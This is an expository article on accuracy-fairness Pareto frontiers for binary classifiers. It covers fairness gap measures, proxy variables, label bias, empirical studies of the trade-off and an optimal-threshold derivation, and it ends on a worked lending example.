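# Accuracy-fairness Pareto frontiers for classifiers: measuring the trade-off and the effect of correlated proxy variables

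## What an accuracy-fairness frontier shows

An accuracy-fairness frontier is a curve that shows the highest accuracy a classifier can reach at each permitted level of disparity between groups of people. Researchers draw it for systems that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or refuse. A bank can use the curve to see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a more equal system. Many papers call the frontier a Pareto front, a Pareto frontier or a trade-off curve.

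### The classifier and its measures

A bank might use a statistical model called a *binary classifier* to decide on loans. The classifier is a rule that turns an applicant's *features*, $X$, into one of two predictions, $\hat Y$, which is 1 for "will repay" and 0 for "will not". The bank lends to the people with a 1. The features are what the bank knows about the applicant, here income, debts, and years at the current address. The *label*, $Y$, is the outcome being predicted, and it equals 1 if the applicant does repay. Nobody knows the label on the day of the decision, and the bank's later record of it may contain errors. The *protected attribute*, $A$, is the characteristic, such as race or sex, used to group people when comparing results. Here it has two values, $a$ and $b$.

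Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first computes a *score*, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank then approves everyone whose score exceeds a *threshold*. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives the share of people who repay for each combination of feature values (*Fairness and Machine Learning*, chapter *Classification*). Approving everyone whose ideal score is above one half gives the fewest errors. Because this score describes everyone with the same feature values, it depends on which features the bank records. If the bank starts to record rent payments, an applicant may move from a group where 70% repay to one where 40% do, even though the applicant has done nothing different.

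Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each group. In group $a$, 300 repaid; the classifier approves 270 of them and 40 of the 200 who did not. In group $b$, 200 repaid; the classifier approves 150 of them and 30 of the 300 who did not. The *base rate*, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% in group $a$ and 40% in group $b$. Four measures describe the classifier.

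| Measure | Formula | Reading | This classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\Pr(\hat Y = Y)$ | How often is the prediction right? | 850 of 1,000, or 85% |
| Demographic parity gap | $\lvert \Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid A{=}a) - \Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid A{=}b)\rvert$ | How far apart are the groups' approval rates? | 62% against 36%: 26 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | $\lvert \Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, A{=}a) - \Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, A{=}b)\rvert$ | How far apart are the approval rates of people who repay? | 90% against 75%: 15 points |
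| Equalized odds | $\Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, A{=}a) = \Pr(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, A{=}b)$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ | Are approval rates equal among people who repay, and also among people who do not? | No: 90% against 75%, and 20% against 10% |

The *true positive rate* is the approval rate among people who repay, and the *false positive rate* is the approval rate among people who do not. A classifier meets equalized odds only if both rates are equal across groups. The gap between groups in each rate measures how far the classifier is from meeting that requirement, so either gap can be an axis of a plot.

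The equal opportunity gap depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Barocas and colleagues warn that work on loan default commonly gives the label 1 to the bad outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. With default as the positive label, the same bank's equal opportunity gap compares the share of defaulters whom the classifier identifies, which is 80% in group $a$ and 90% in group $b$. The gap falls from 15 points to 10, although the bank's decisions are the same. The demographic parity gap stays at 26 points.

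### Dominance and the frontier

Now let the bank have four candidate models, the one above and three others, and let it measure fairness by the demographic parity gap.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85% | 26 points |
| Model 2 | 83% | 14 points |
| Model 3 | 80% | 15 points |
| Model 4 | 78% | 4 points |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. Model 2 dominates Model 3 because its accuracy is three points higher and its gap is one point smaller. A bank that cares only about these two numbers has no reason to use Model 3, whatever weight it gives to each. None of Models 1, 2 and 4 dominates another. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the gap by twelve. Moving from Model 2 to Model 4 lowers accuracy by another five points and narrows the gap by another ten. Deciding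 whether either move is worthwhile requires a judgement about lending and fairness.

Some economists use a stricter comparison. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), one algorithm dominates another only if its loss in the first group, its loss in the second group, and its disparity are all no worse. Under this rule, a model that makes more mistakes about one group can't dominate by making up for them in the other, as it could if the comparison used overall accuracy.

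Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, give a formal definition of the frontier. Let $\mathcal H$ be a stated set of classifiers, $\Phi(h)$ the fairness gap of a classifier $h$, and $\psi$ a required level of accuracy. Then

$$\tau(\psi) = \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \Phi(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}(h) \ge \psi .$$

The formula gives the smallest gap among the classifiers that are accurate enough. If $\mathcal H$ contains just the bank's four models, only Model 1 meets a requirement of 84%, so the smallest gap is 26 points. At 82%, Model 2 also qualifies and the smallest gap falls to 14. It is still 14 at 80%, because Model 2 has a smaller gap than Model 3, and drops to 4 at 78%. Above 85%, no model qualifies, and Taufiq and colleagues set the value to 1, the largest possible gap.

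The *frontier* is the set of undominated pairs, which here are the points of Models 1, 2 and 4. It differs from the graph of $\tau$ only where that graph is flat. For example, when accuracy must be at least 80%, the smallest gap is 14 points, but the model that achieves it has 83% accuracy, so the pair (80%, 14) is not on the frontier. Fixing the largest permitted gap and maximizing accuracy gives the same undominated points.

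With four models, the graph is a staircase. With a large set of classifiers, the steps shrink until the graph looks like a curve, whose position depends on the set chosen. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses all measurable functions, which in practice means every rule anyone could write down. The frontier over all rules that use the given features, when the data distribution is known, is the *best-possible frontier*. Taufiq and colleagues instead use one family of models, such as neural networks, and obtain a *model-class frontier*. On the same features, a model-class frontier can match the best-possible frontier but cannot exceed it.

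### The axes, the two ends and the space inside

Papers lay out the plot differently, so a reader has to check the axes first. Taufiq and colleagues put the fairness gap on the vertical axis and accuracy on the horizontal axis, so good models lie at the lower right. The legal essay *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) plots accuracy against fairness, so good models lie at the upper right. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) plots error and unfairness, so the best corner is the lower left and the frontier is a lower bound on what other methods can reach.

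The curve runs from the most accurate classifier in the set, whatever its gap, to a classifier with zero gap. A frontier for any of these gaps can always reach zero, because a bank that refuses everyone treats the two groups identically. On the 1,000 borrowers above, that policy would be right half the time. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, make the same point with a classifier that decides at random, which is perfectly fair by almost every measure but undesirable. The informative number is therefore the highest accuracy possible at zero gap, called the *accuracy at perfect fairness*. The *cost of fairness* is the best unconstrained accuracy minus this number.

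*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) presents frontiers in which a classifier could typically satisfy a single group fairness measure exactly with little loss of accuracy. Requiring individual fairness (similar treatment of similar people) as well as a group measure could reduce accuracy considerably more.

If a classifier lies inside the curve, on the side away from the good corner, as Model 3 does, another classifier in the set has a smaller gap at the same accuracy or higher accuracy at the same gap. American constitutional law requires "narrow tailoring" when a government classifies people by race, meaning that the policy must fit its purpose closely. Ho and Xiang argue that a policy inside the curve should fail this test because a better one was available.

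Whether a loss is avoidable depends on the set $\mathcal H$, though. If Model 2 relied on information that the bank may not lawfully use, the loss in Model 3 would not be avoidable for that bank. The bank also measures its models on a finite sample, so a small shortfall, such as the one-point difference in gap between Models 2 and 3, could be due to chance.

### Proxies, and why leaving out the attribute is not enough

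The most common restriction on the set of classifiers concerns their use of the protected attribute. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, distinguish *group-aware* classifiers, which receive both $X$ and $A$ when making a decision, from *group-blind* classifiers, which receive only $X$. A developer may still use the protected attribute to train or audit a group-blind classifier. The law often requires classifiers to be group-blind. Hou and Zhang cite the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions, and Ho and Xiang note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars race-based decisions on loans.

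Group membership can influence a classifier's decisions even when it is not an input, because other features, called *proxies*, carry information about it. Suppose 80% of applicants in group $a$ live in the west of a city and 80% of applicants in group $b$ live in the east. A rule that approves every western applicant and refuses every eastern one uses only the address, but it approves 80% of group $a$ and 20% of group $b$, a demographic parity gap of 60 percentage points. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) use the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that persists after the group attribute is removed.

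(Kamiran and Calders also use "proxy" in the opposite direction. In one of their scenarios ethnicity stands in for something the bank cannot observe, namely whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. That is a reason why the attribute can improve accuracy, and why a lender might be tempted to use it.)

A proxy can be less obvious than the address. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but many weak signals together can identify it fairly well. If a classifier that used the protected attribute is retrained without it on a rich enough set of features, it can learn a substitute from the remaining features and make essentially the same decisions.

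Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, observed something close to this on US census data, where the task is to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000. They examined an algorithm from Liu and Vicente (2020), *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, designed to trace the frontier without access to the protected attribute. To reconstruct its decisions, they sorted people into 25 bins of estimated probability and counted each group's approvals in each bin. At the most accurate end of the frontier, both groups faced roughly the same threshold. At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, the algorithm in effect applied a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, as a group-aware classifier would, though the thresholds were somewhat blurred. Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, and it covers one algorithm on one data set, but the other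 features clearly let the algorithm infer group membership approximately.

Proxies can produce a disparity that nobody intends, but they are also a group-blind classifier's only means of reducing a disparity by treating the groups differently. How well it can do so depends on how well the features predict the group. Hou and Zhang trace the extra loss of group-blind classifiers to errors in predicting the missing attribute, and find that under a very strict fairness requirement this loss can leave the classifier with no useful accuracy.

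A group-aware classifier can always ignore the group attribute, so the best possible group-aware frontier is never worse than the group-blind one on the same remaining features, and it is often better. In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, accuracy is clearly lower without the attribute, by an amount that varies with the data. Ho and Xiang explain one way this happens with a hypothetical hiring model. The number of elective computer science courses taken predicts job performance well among majority candidates but hardly at all among minority candidates, who have taken fewer of them partly because they felt alienated in the curriculum. A blind model puts weight on the courses for everybody and passes over strong minority candidates. A model that uses group membership can dominate the blind one by being more accurate and, on many measures, fairer, though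 Ho and Xiang add that American courts may well forbid such a model.

### Where the plot came from and who uses it

The plot applies multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once. Hiring specialists used it before machine learning researchers did. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, studied employers who combine ability tests, interviews and work samples into one weighted score. Psychologists knew how to choose the weights that best predict job performance, but they had to use trial and error to find weights that did nearly as well and selected more minority candidates. De Corte and colleagues computed the whole set of undominated weightings. They also had a legal motive, since US law calls for a search for alternatives that are about as valid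 and have less adverse impact.

In machine learning, Kamiran and Calders described classification without discrimination as a multi-objective problem in 2011 and worked out the theoretically optimal trade-off for some classifiers. Many of the training methods that followed added a penalty for unfairness to the usual objective, so the developer had to decide in advance how much weight to give fairness. Around 2020, Wei and Niethammer, and also Liu and Vicente, computed the entire front so that people could see the options before choosing one. Wei and Niethammer may have been the first in algorithmic fairness to argue for Pareto optimality by name, as they thought, but the underlying idea was already in Kamiran and Calders's 2011 work.

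Researchers now use the frontier to compare fair classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues argue that any method used for this should close the gap between the curve it estimates and the best achievable one. Wei and Niethammer imagine a regulator using the curve to choose an acceptable classifier. Wilms and Heitz connect it to discrimination lawsuits, where a court may ask whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman and colleagues (2023) examine the long-standing trade-off in hiring for video interviews and similar sources, which can yield thousands of data points per applicant.

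### What a frontier depends on

All these uses require the people involved to look at the same curve, but the curve can change with the data, the definition of the outcome and the fairness measure. Taufiq and colleagues imagine two sets of crime records, one from a community where crime rates are the same across racial groups and one from a community where they are unequal for historical reasons. Treating the groups equally reduces accuracy more in the second, so a limit on the gap that is easy to meet in one place may require a large loss of accuracy in another. The bank's curve would also change if it counted a late payment as a failure to repay. The choice of measure can matter even more. A classifier that predicted all 1,000 borrowers correctly would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 20 points, the difference in base rates. At that level of accuracy,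 there would be a trade-off under demographic parity but not under equal opportunity.

The model class also affects the frontier. In the census comparison, Liu and Vicente's algorithm fell short of Wilms and Heitz's curve, even at its most accurate end, where the ideal rule uses one threshold for both groups and knowing the group gives no advantage. Wilms and Heitz attribute that shortfall to the algorithm's limits. No technical design can beat their benchmark for a given set of features, but a bank that adds rent payments to its files, or deletes addresses from them, has a new curve. Every frontier depends on a population, a label, a fairness measure, a model class and a feature set.

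## Choosing the label, the accuracy measure and the fairness measure

Before computing a frontier, an analyst has to choose a label, an accuracy measure and a fairness measure. Each choice can determine whether the frontier shows a trade-off, so two analysts can study the same bank and disagree about whether making its classifier fairer reduces accuracy.

### The fairness measure

A perfect predictor makes no errors in any group, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal. Among the 1,000 borrowers described earlier, the base rates differ by 20 points. To approve both groups at the same rate, the bank would have to misclassify at least 100 borrowers, for instance by refusing 100 people in group $a$ who would have repaid. Demographic parity therefore lowers the maximum accuracy from 100% to 90%, while equal opportunity leaves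 it at 100%.

With an imperfect predictor the order can reverse. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give an example with exam scores. Half of each group is qualified, and qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in group $a$ and 1 in group $b$, the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates the two kinds of people less well in group $b$. All scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule sets each group's threshold halfway between its two averages, at 2 in group $a$ and 2.5 in group $b$. If the groups are the same size, the normal distribution gives these results:

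| Thresholds for $a$ and $b$ | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2.5 | 95.5% | 0 points | 4.4 points |
| about 2.3 for both | 95.1% | 4.3 points | 0 points |
| 2 for both | 94.3% | 6.8 points | 0 points |

The most accurate rule already accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. Meeting equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and creates a demographic parity gap.

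Dutta and colleagues measure how well the features separate the two classes in a group by the *Chernoff information*,

$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \int P_0(x)^{1-u}\, P_1(x)^{u}\, dx ,$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the feature distributions of people with negative and positive labels. The best classifier's error rate shrinks roughly like $e^{-C}$, so a larger value means easier classification. In the exam example it is 2 in group $a$ and 9/8 in group $b$. They prove that if the two values differ, the most accurate classifiers violate equal opportunity, and any pair that satisfies it loses accuracy in at least one group. The main proof assumes that each group has as many positives as negatives. It also measures accuracy and fairness by error exponents like $C$, which only approximate the error rates themselves.

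### The label

The label in a data set records what somebody observed or decided, which can differ from the outcome that matters. An employer wants to know who would do a job well, but its files show only whom past managers hired. A parole board wants to know who would commit another crime, but police data show arrests. If errors in the record affect one group more than another, the data have *label bias*. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) cites one estimate that Black suspects in the United States are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, and others that put the gap between 9% and 22%.

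Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 500 from each group, and 250 in each group would do the job well. Past managers hired all 250 capable applicants in group $a$ but only 200 of the 250 in group $b$, and hired no one else. The hiring records therefore show base rates of 50% and 40%, although the true rate is 50% in both groups. An employer could use any of three models.

| Model | Accuracy against the files | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy against true ability |
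|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 10 points | 95% |
| Also hires the 50 capable people they overlooked | 95% | 0 points | 100% |
| Also hires 50 rejected people from group $b$ at random | 95% | 0 points | about 92% |

Closing the gap lowers the second model's accuracy by five points when measured against the files, but raises it by five points when measured against ability. The third model has the same recorded accuracy and the same gap as the second, so a plot drawn from the files would put them at the same point. But only about eight of the third model's 50 extra hires would do well, which makes it worse than copying the managers. When labels are biased, a fairer model can have higher true accuracy, but the improvement depends on which people the model adds.

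The bias also distorts some fairness measures. The demographic parity gap does not depend on the label, so the model that copies the managers has a 10-point gap whichever label is used. Its equal opportunity gap is zero when measured against the files but 20 points when measured against true ability, because the model hires every capable person in group $a$ and only 80% of those in group $b$. An auditor who had only the files would find that this model satisfied equalized odds.

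True labels are usually unavailable, so Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated them (*Unlocking Fairness*, 2019). They used artificial data and the COMPAS data, which record whether people in one Florida county reoffended within two years. They treated the COMPAS records as the truth, corrupted a share of them to the disadvantage of one group, trained classifiers on the corrupted labels and scored the results against both versions. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with *recall* (the true positive rate). They measured fairness as the ratio between the groups' selection rates. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one against the corrupted labels, but they scored better against the uncorrupted labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias.

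Wick and colleagues state that the result assumes the true labels do not differ by group. The labels in the COMPAS records do differ, so the team resampled the test data to remove the difference. When they left the difference in, fairness lowered accuracy at first and raised it only once the label bias was large.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer feared that the paper attacked a straw man. The reviewer thought that most researchers either assume correct labels or know that they are measuring accuracy against biased ones, and pointed out that Fish and colleagues had already tested fair classifiers on simulated label bias. After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer conceded that confusion about this might be more common than the reviewer had first thought. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

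Later experiments found that the effect of label bias varied between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data and left the test data unchanged. On the census income data, changing 20% of women's positive labels raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.21. On the COMPAS data, changing the same share of Black defendants' positive labels raised the gap from 0.17 to 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

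Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to proxies. The other features in the census data identify a person's sex very well, so a model can learn the bias against women and apply it mainly to them. The COMPAS features identify race less well, and there the corrupted labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups. These results describe fairness gaps but don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if the gaps were closed. The test labels may also be biased themselves.

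### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although many institutions assume there is. Cofone quotes a 2023 funding call from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that refers to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness". A recorded label stands in for something that nobody can measure directly, such as being a good employee, so a model that matches the labels less accurately may be no worse at predicting what the employer cares about. Developers can also usually find several models with similar accuracy but different disparities.

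Cofone argues that a trade-off requires a fairness measure that does not include accuracy and a label that closely tracks the real outcome and is free of bias. A skin cancer classifier could meet these conditions under demographic parity. Biopsies give reliable labels, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin, so forcing equal rates of positive predictions across skin tones would lead to needless biopsies or missed cancers. Cofone regards such cases as uncommon.

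The argument works against anyone who treats a curve drawn from arrest records as showing how much public safety must be given up for fairness, but its conditions are too strict. Cofone holds that equalized odds and equal opportunity cannot conflict with accuracy because they are built from error rates. In the exam example, however, the labels are correct and the most accurate rule still fails equal opportunity. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains more generally that when base rates differ, even an optimal predictor will usually have different error rates in different groups. Equalized odds restricts how errors are distributed across groups, and a classifier can satisfy it by making more errors in the group it served better.

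A noisy label also leaves the trade-off in place, but random noise makes the accuracy lost to fairness look smaller than it is. Suppose the recorded label is wrong for a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of people, whatever their group or features. A classifier with true accuracy $\alpha$ then has a recorded accuracy of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\alpha$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true loss of five percentage points is recorded as a loss of four.

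When labels are biased, a fairness adjustment that appears to reduce accuracy can actually increase it, as Cofone says, but only if the adjustment roughly undoes the bias. Cofone concedes in a footnote that an adjustment may correct too little or too much. Someone who suspects label bias therefore needs a better label, or at least an estimate of the bias's direction and size. *Classification* suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop training models on labelled data for that decision.

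Dutta and colleagues also argue that the trade-off need not exist, but they assume the labels are correct and place the bias in the features. They prove that one can always construct "ideal" feature distributions on which a fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, the ideal version lowers the average score of unqualified people in group $b$ from 1 to 0, the same average as in group $a$. A threshold of 2 is then best for both groups.

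That gives the exam's designers a target, but it does not help a school that has to use today's scores. With a threshold of 2, the school accepts 16% of unqualified applicants in group $b$ instead of 7%, and if the labels are correct, these acceptances are mistakes. Collecting more information does help. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves the separation in a group exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Adding the second test from their example would raise group $b$'s accuracy from 90.9% to 92.7% at the same true positive rate.

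### The accuracy measure

Plain accuracy counts every error equally, which can hide a trade-off when positive labels are rare. Suppose that 12% of a population will go to jail in the next year and that nobody's estimated risk exceeds 50%. The most accurate classifier flags no one. It is right 88% of the time and treats all groups identically, so the frontier is a single point and fairness requires no loss of accuracy. But a county that wanted to offer help to people at risk of jail could not use this classifier to find them.

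Other measures lead to different decisions from the same probabilities. Here $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

| Measure | What it counts | Best rule without a fairness requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are right | Select everyone above 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate | Select everyone above the base rate, here 12% |
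| Cost-weighted loss | Total cost of the errors | Select everyone above $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$ |
| Precision among the top $k$ | Share of the $k$ selected people whose label is positive | Select the $k$ people with the highest probabilities |

A cost-weighted loss requires the analyst to specify the cost of each type of error. If a bad loan costs a bank five times as much as a missed good one, the bank should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds five in six. Balanced accuracy sets the weights implicitly, by counting the positive and negative classes equally regardless of how common each is. This prevents a classifier that always predicts the more common class from scoring best, but the rarity of an outcome is a poor guide to the harm of missing it. The choice of measure also changes the classification threshold, and two groups with similar shares of people whose predicted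 probability is above 50% may have very different shares above 12%.

Precision among the top $k$ suits a programme with a fixed number of places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, point out that once $k$ and the data are fixed, precision determines both recall and accuracy. The same model therefore scores highest on all three measures, but the size of a loss can differ greatly between them. One of their projects selects 10,000 students from about 300,000. If precision falls by one percentage point, the programme reaches 100 fewer students who would have dropped out and gives their places to 100 who would not have. These 200 extra errors lower accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points.

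### How large the trade-off is in practice

Rodolfa and colleagues looked for trade-offs in four settings, three from their earlier work with government agencies and a fourth they built from public data.

| Setting | Predicted outcome | Number selected | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
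| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| School fundraising on DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

They measured fairness by the ratio between the groups' recall, where recall is the share of the need in a group that the programme reaches. For each setting, they trained many models on past data. They then chose a separate threshold for each group so that recall was equal and the total number selected stayed the same. They tested these thresholds on a later period, and repeated the test over five to ten periods, depending on the setting.

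In the unadjusted models, recall was about 50% higher for white people in the jail project, and the disparity reached 250% in the school project. The adjustment reduced the disparities substantially, and average precision differed by no more than one percentage point between the adjusted and unadjusted models in any setting ($p$-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With so few test periods, a small loss of precision could go undetected, and in the school project even half a point would mean 50 fewer at-risk students reached. Still, the observed differences in precision are much smaller than the disparities that the adjustment removed.

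The loss of precision equals the share of places reassigned, multiplied by the difference in risk between the people who lose places and those who gain them. If 50 of 500 places move from people with a 45% risk to people with a 40% risk, precision falls by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that small programmes lose little precision because people with real need are common on both sides of the cut-off. They expect larger losses where a budget reaches further down the list, or where the features predict much worse for one group. But when they varied the size of the jail programme, precision stayed essentially the same with and without the adjustment. All these results rely on group-specific thresholds, which a lender barred from using race could not apply.

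Other researchers describe the conflict as nearly unavoidable. Wick and colleagues quote Berk and colleagues (2017), who wrote that demanding fairness always reduces accuracy. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that a learned score violates the score versions of demographic parity and equalized odds more strongly as it approaches the best possible score. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the equalized odds result must apply to cases where even the best score leaves some uncertainty.

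Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Berk and colleagues are right that a fairness requirement cannot raise the best achievable accuracy if the label and the data stay the same. Wick and colleagues found gains because they scored the classifiers against a different label from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns the size of a fairness violation, while Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by removing one. Removing a large violation can reduce accuracy only slightly, because the people nearest a threshold are almost as likely to be classified correctly on either side of it. Moving a threshold from 50% to 45% admits people for whom a positive prediction is wrong only slightly more often than it is right, and each further step loses more accuracy than the last.

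The choice of fairness measure accounts for another part. Rodolfa and colleagues equalized recall, which allows a programme to select more people from a group with greater need. Demographic parity does not allow this because it requires equal selection rates, and with the 1,000 borrowers it lowered a perfect predictor's accuracy by ten points. Small losses under equal recall are therefore no reason to expect small losses under demographic parity, especially where base rates differ widely between groups and the features predict well.

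## Computing the frontier when the population is known

Anyone who knows the population can calculate exactly how much a fairness requirement lowers the best achievable accuracy. Knowing the population means knowing how common each combination of features and group is, and what share of the people with that combination have a positive label. No bank knows this, and estimating the frontier from samples adds error. But the calculation gives the best possible frontier and shows which people must receive different decisions to close a gap between groups.

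### From a fairness limit to two thresholds

Let the protected attribute $A$ be 0 or 1, where group 1 is the group that the most accurate rule selects more often. Let $\pi_a$ be group $a$'s share of the population, and let $\eta(x,a)$ be the probability of a positive label for someone in group $a$ with features $x$. A group-aware classifier $f(x,a)$ gives the probability of selecting that person, which is 0 or 1 for most people.

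Selecting someone is a mistake with probability $1-\eta$, and refusing them is a mistake with probability $\eta$. The error rate of the classifier is therefore

$$R(f) = \mathbb E\big[(1-\eta)f + \eta(1-f)\big] = \mathbb E[\eta] + \mathbb E\big[(1-2\eta)\,f\big].$$

The demographic parity gap is also an average over people:

$$\Delta(f) = \Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)-\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}0) = \mathbb E\left[\frac{2A-1}{\pi_A}\,f\right].$$

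The factor $2A-1$ is $+1$ in group 1 and $-1$ in group 0, so selecting someone from group 1 widens the gap and selecting someone from group 0 narrows it. Dividing by $\pi_A$ turns a share of the population into a share of the group.

Now put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on the gap and minimise the sum:

$$R(f)+\lambda\,\Delta(f) = \mathbb E[\eta] + \mathbb E\left[f\cdot\Big(1-2\eta+\lambda\,\frac{2A-1}{\pi_A}\Big)\right].$$

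The limit on the gap tied everybody's decisions together, but in this sum each person contributes a separate term. The best choice is to select exactly those people whose bracket is negative, which means everyone in group $a$ with

$$\eta(x,a) > \frac12 + \frac{(2a-1)\,\lambda}{2\pi_a}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, both thresholds are one half. As $\lambda$ rises, the threshold goes up in group 1 and down in group 0.

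If the rule $f^*$ minimises the sum for some $\lambda$ and its gap is exactly the limit set by the analyst, it also solves the original problem of making the fewest errors within that limit. Any other rule $f$ within the limit has $R(f) \ge R(f^*) + \lambda\,(\Delta(f^*)-\Delta(f))$. The last term cannot be negative, so $f$ makes at least as many errors as $f^*$.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived thresholds of this kind for any permitted gap, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with a gap of zero. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive them from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms. In both problems the best rule ranks cases by what each one gains relative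 to what it uses up. Zeng and colleagues also prove that as $\lambda$ rises from zero, the gap never grows and the error rate never falls. An analyst can therefore start at zero and raise $\lambda$ until the gap meets the limit. Sharma and colleagues show that $\lambda$ never needs to exceed the population share of the larger group. At that value the rule refuses practically everyone in group 1 and selects practically everyone in group 0, so the gap has already reversed.

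The method extends to other losses and to more groups. With unequal error costs, the starting threshold is $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$ instead of one half. With more than two groups, each group has its own shift. Under exact demographic parity, the shifts weighted by group size add up to zero.

### A population small enough to solve by hand

In this example, 1,000 people are split equally between two groups, and each person has either a high or a low score. The label is positive for 90% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers in both groups.

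| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) |
| Low scorers | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) |
| Positive labels | 380 | 240 |
| Positive labels among high scorers | 360 | 180 |

The most accurate rule selects the high scorers. It correctly classifies 540 of the 600 high scorers and 320 of the 400 low scorers, so its accuracy is 86%. The demographic parity gap is 40 points, because the rule selects 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. The equal opportunity gap is about 20 points, since the true positive rates are 360 out of 380 (94.7%) and 180 out of 240 (75%). People with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label in both groups, and the gaps arise only because fewer people in group 0 have a high score.

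There are two sensible ways to close the demographic parity gap. The first is to select more people from group 0. All its high scorers are already selected, so the extra 200 must come from its 300 low scorers. Refusing a low scorer is right 80% of the time and selecting one is right 20% of the time, so each change loses 0.6 correct decisions on average. Selecting 200 of them (two thirds) therefore loses 120 correct decisions and lowers accuracy to 74%.

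The second way is to refuse 200 of group 1's high scorers. Each refusal loses 0.8 correct decisions on average, because selecting a high scorer is right 90% of the time and refusing one is right only 10%. Accuracy would fall to 70%. The first way loses less accuracy, and no mixture of the two loses less than that, so fairness lowers accuracy by 12 points for this feature set.

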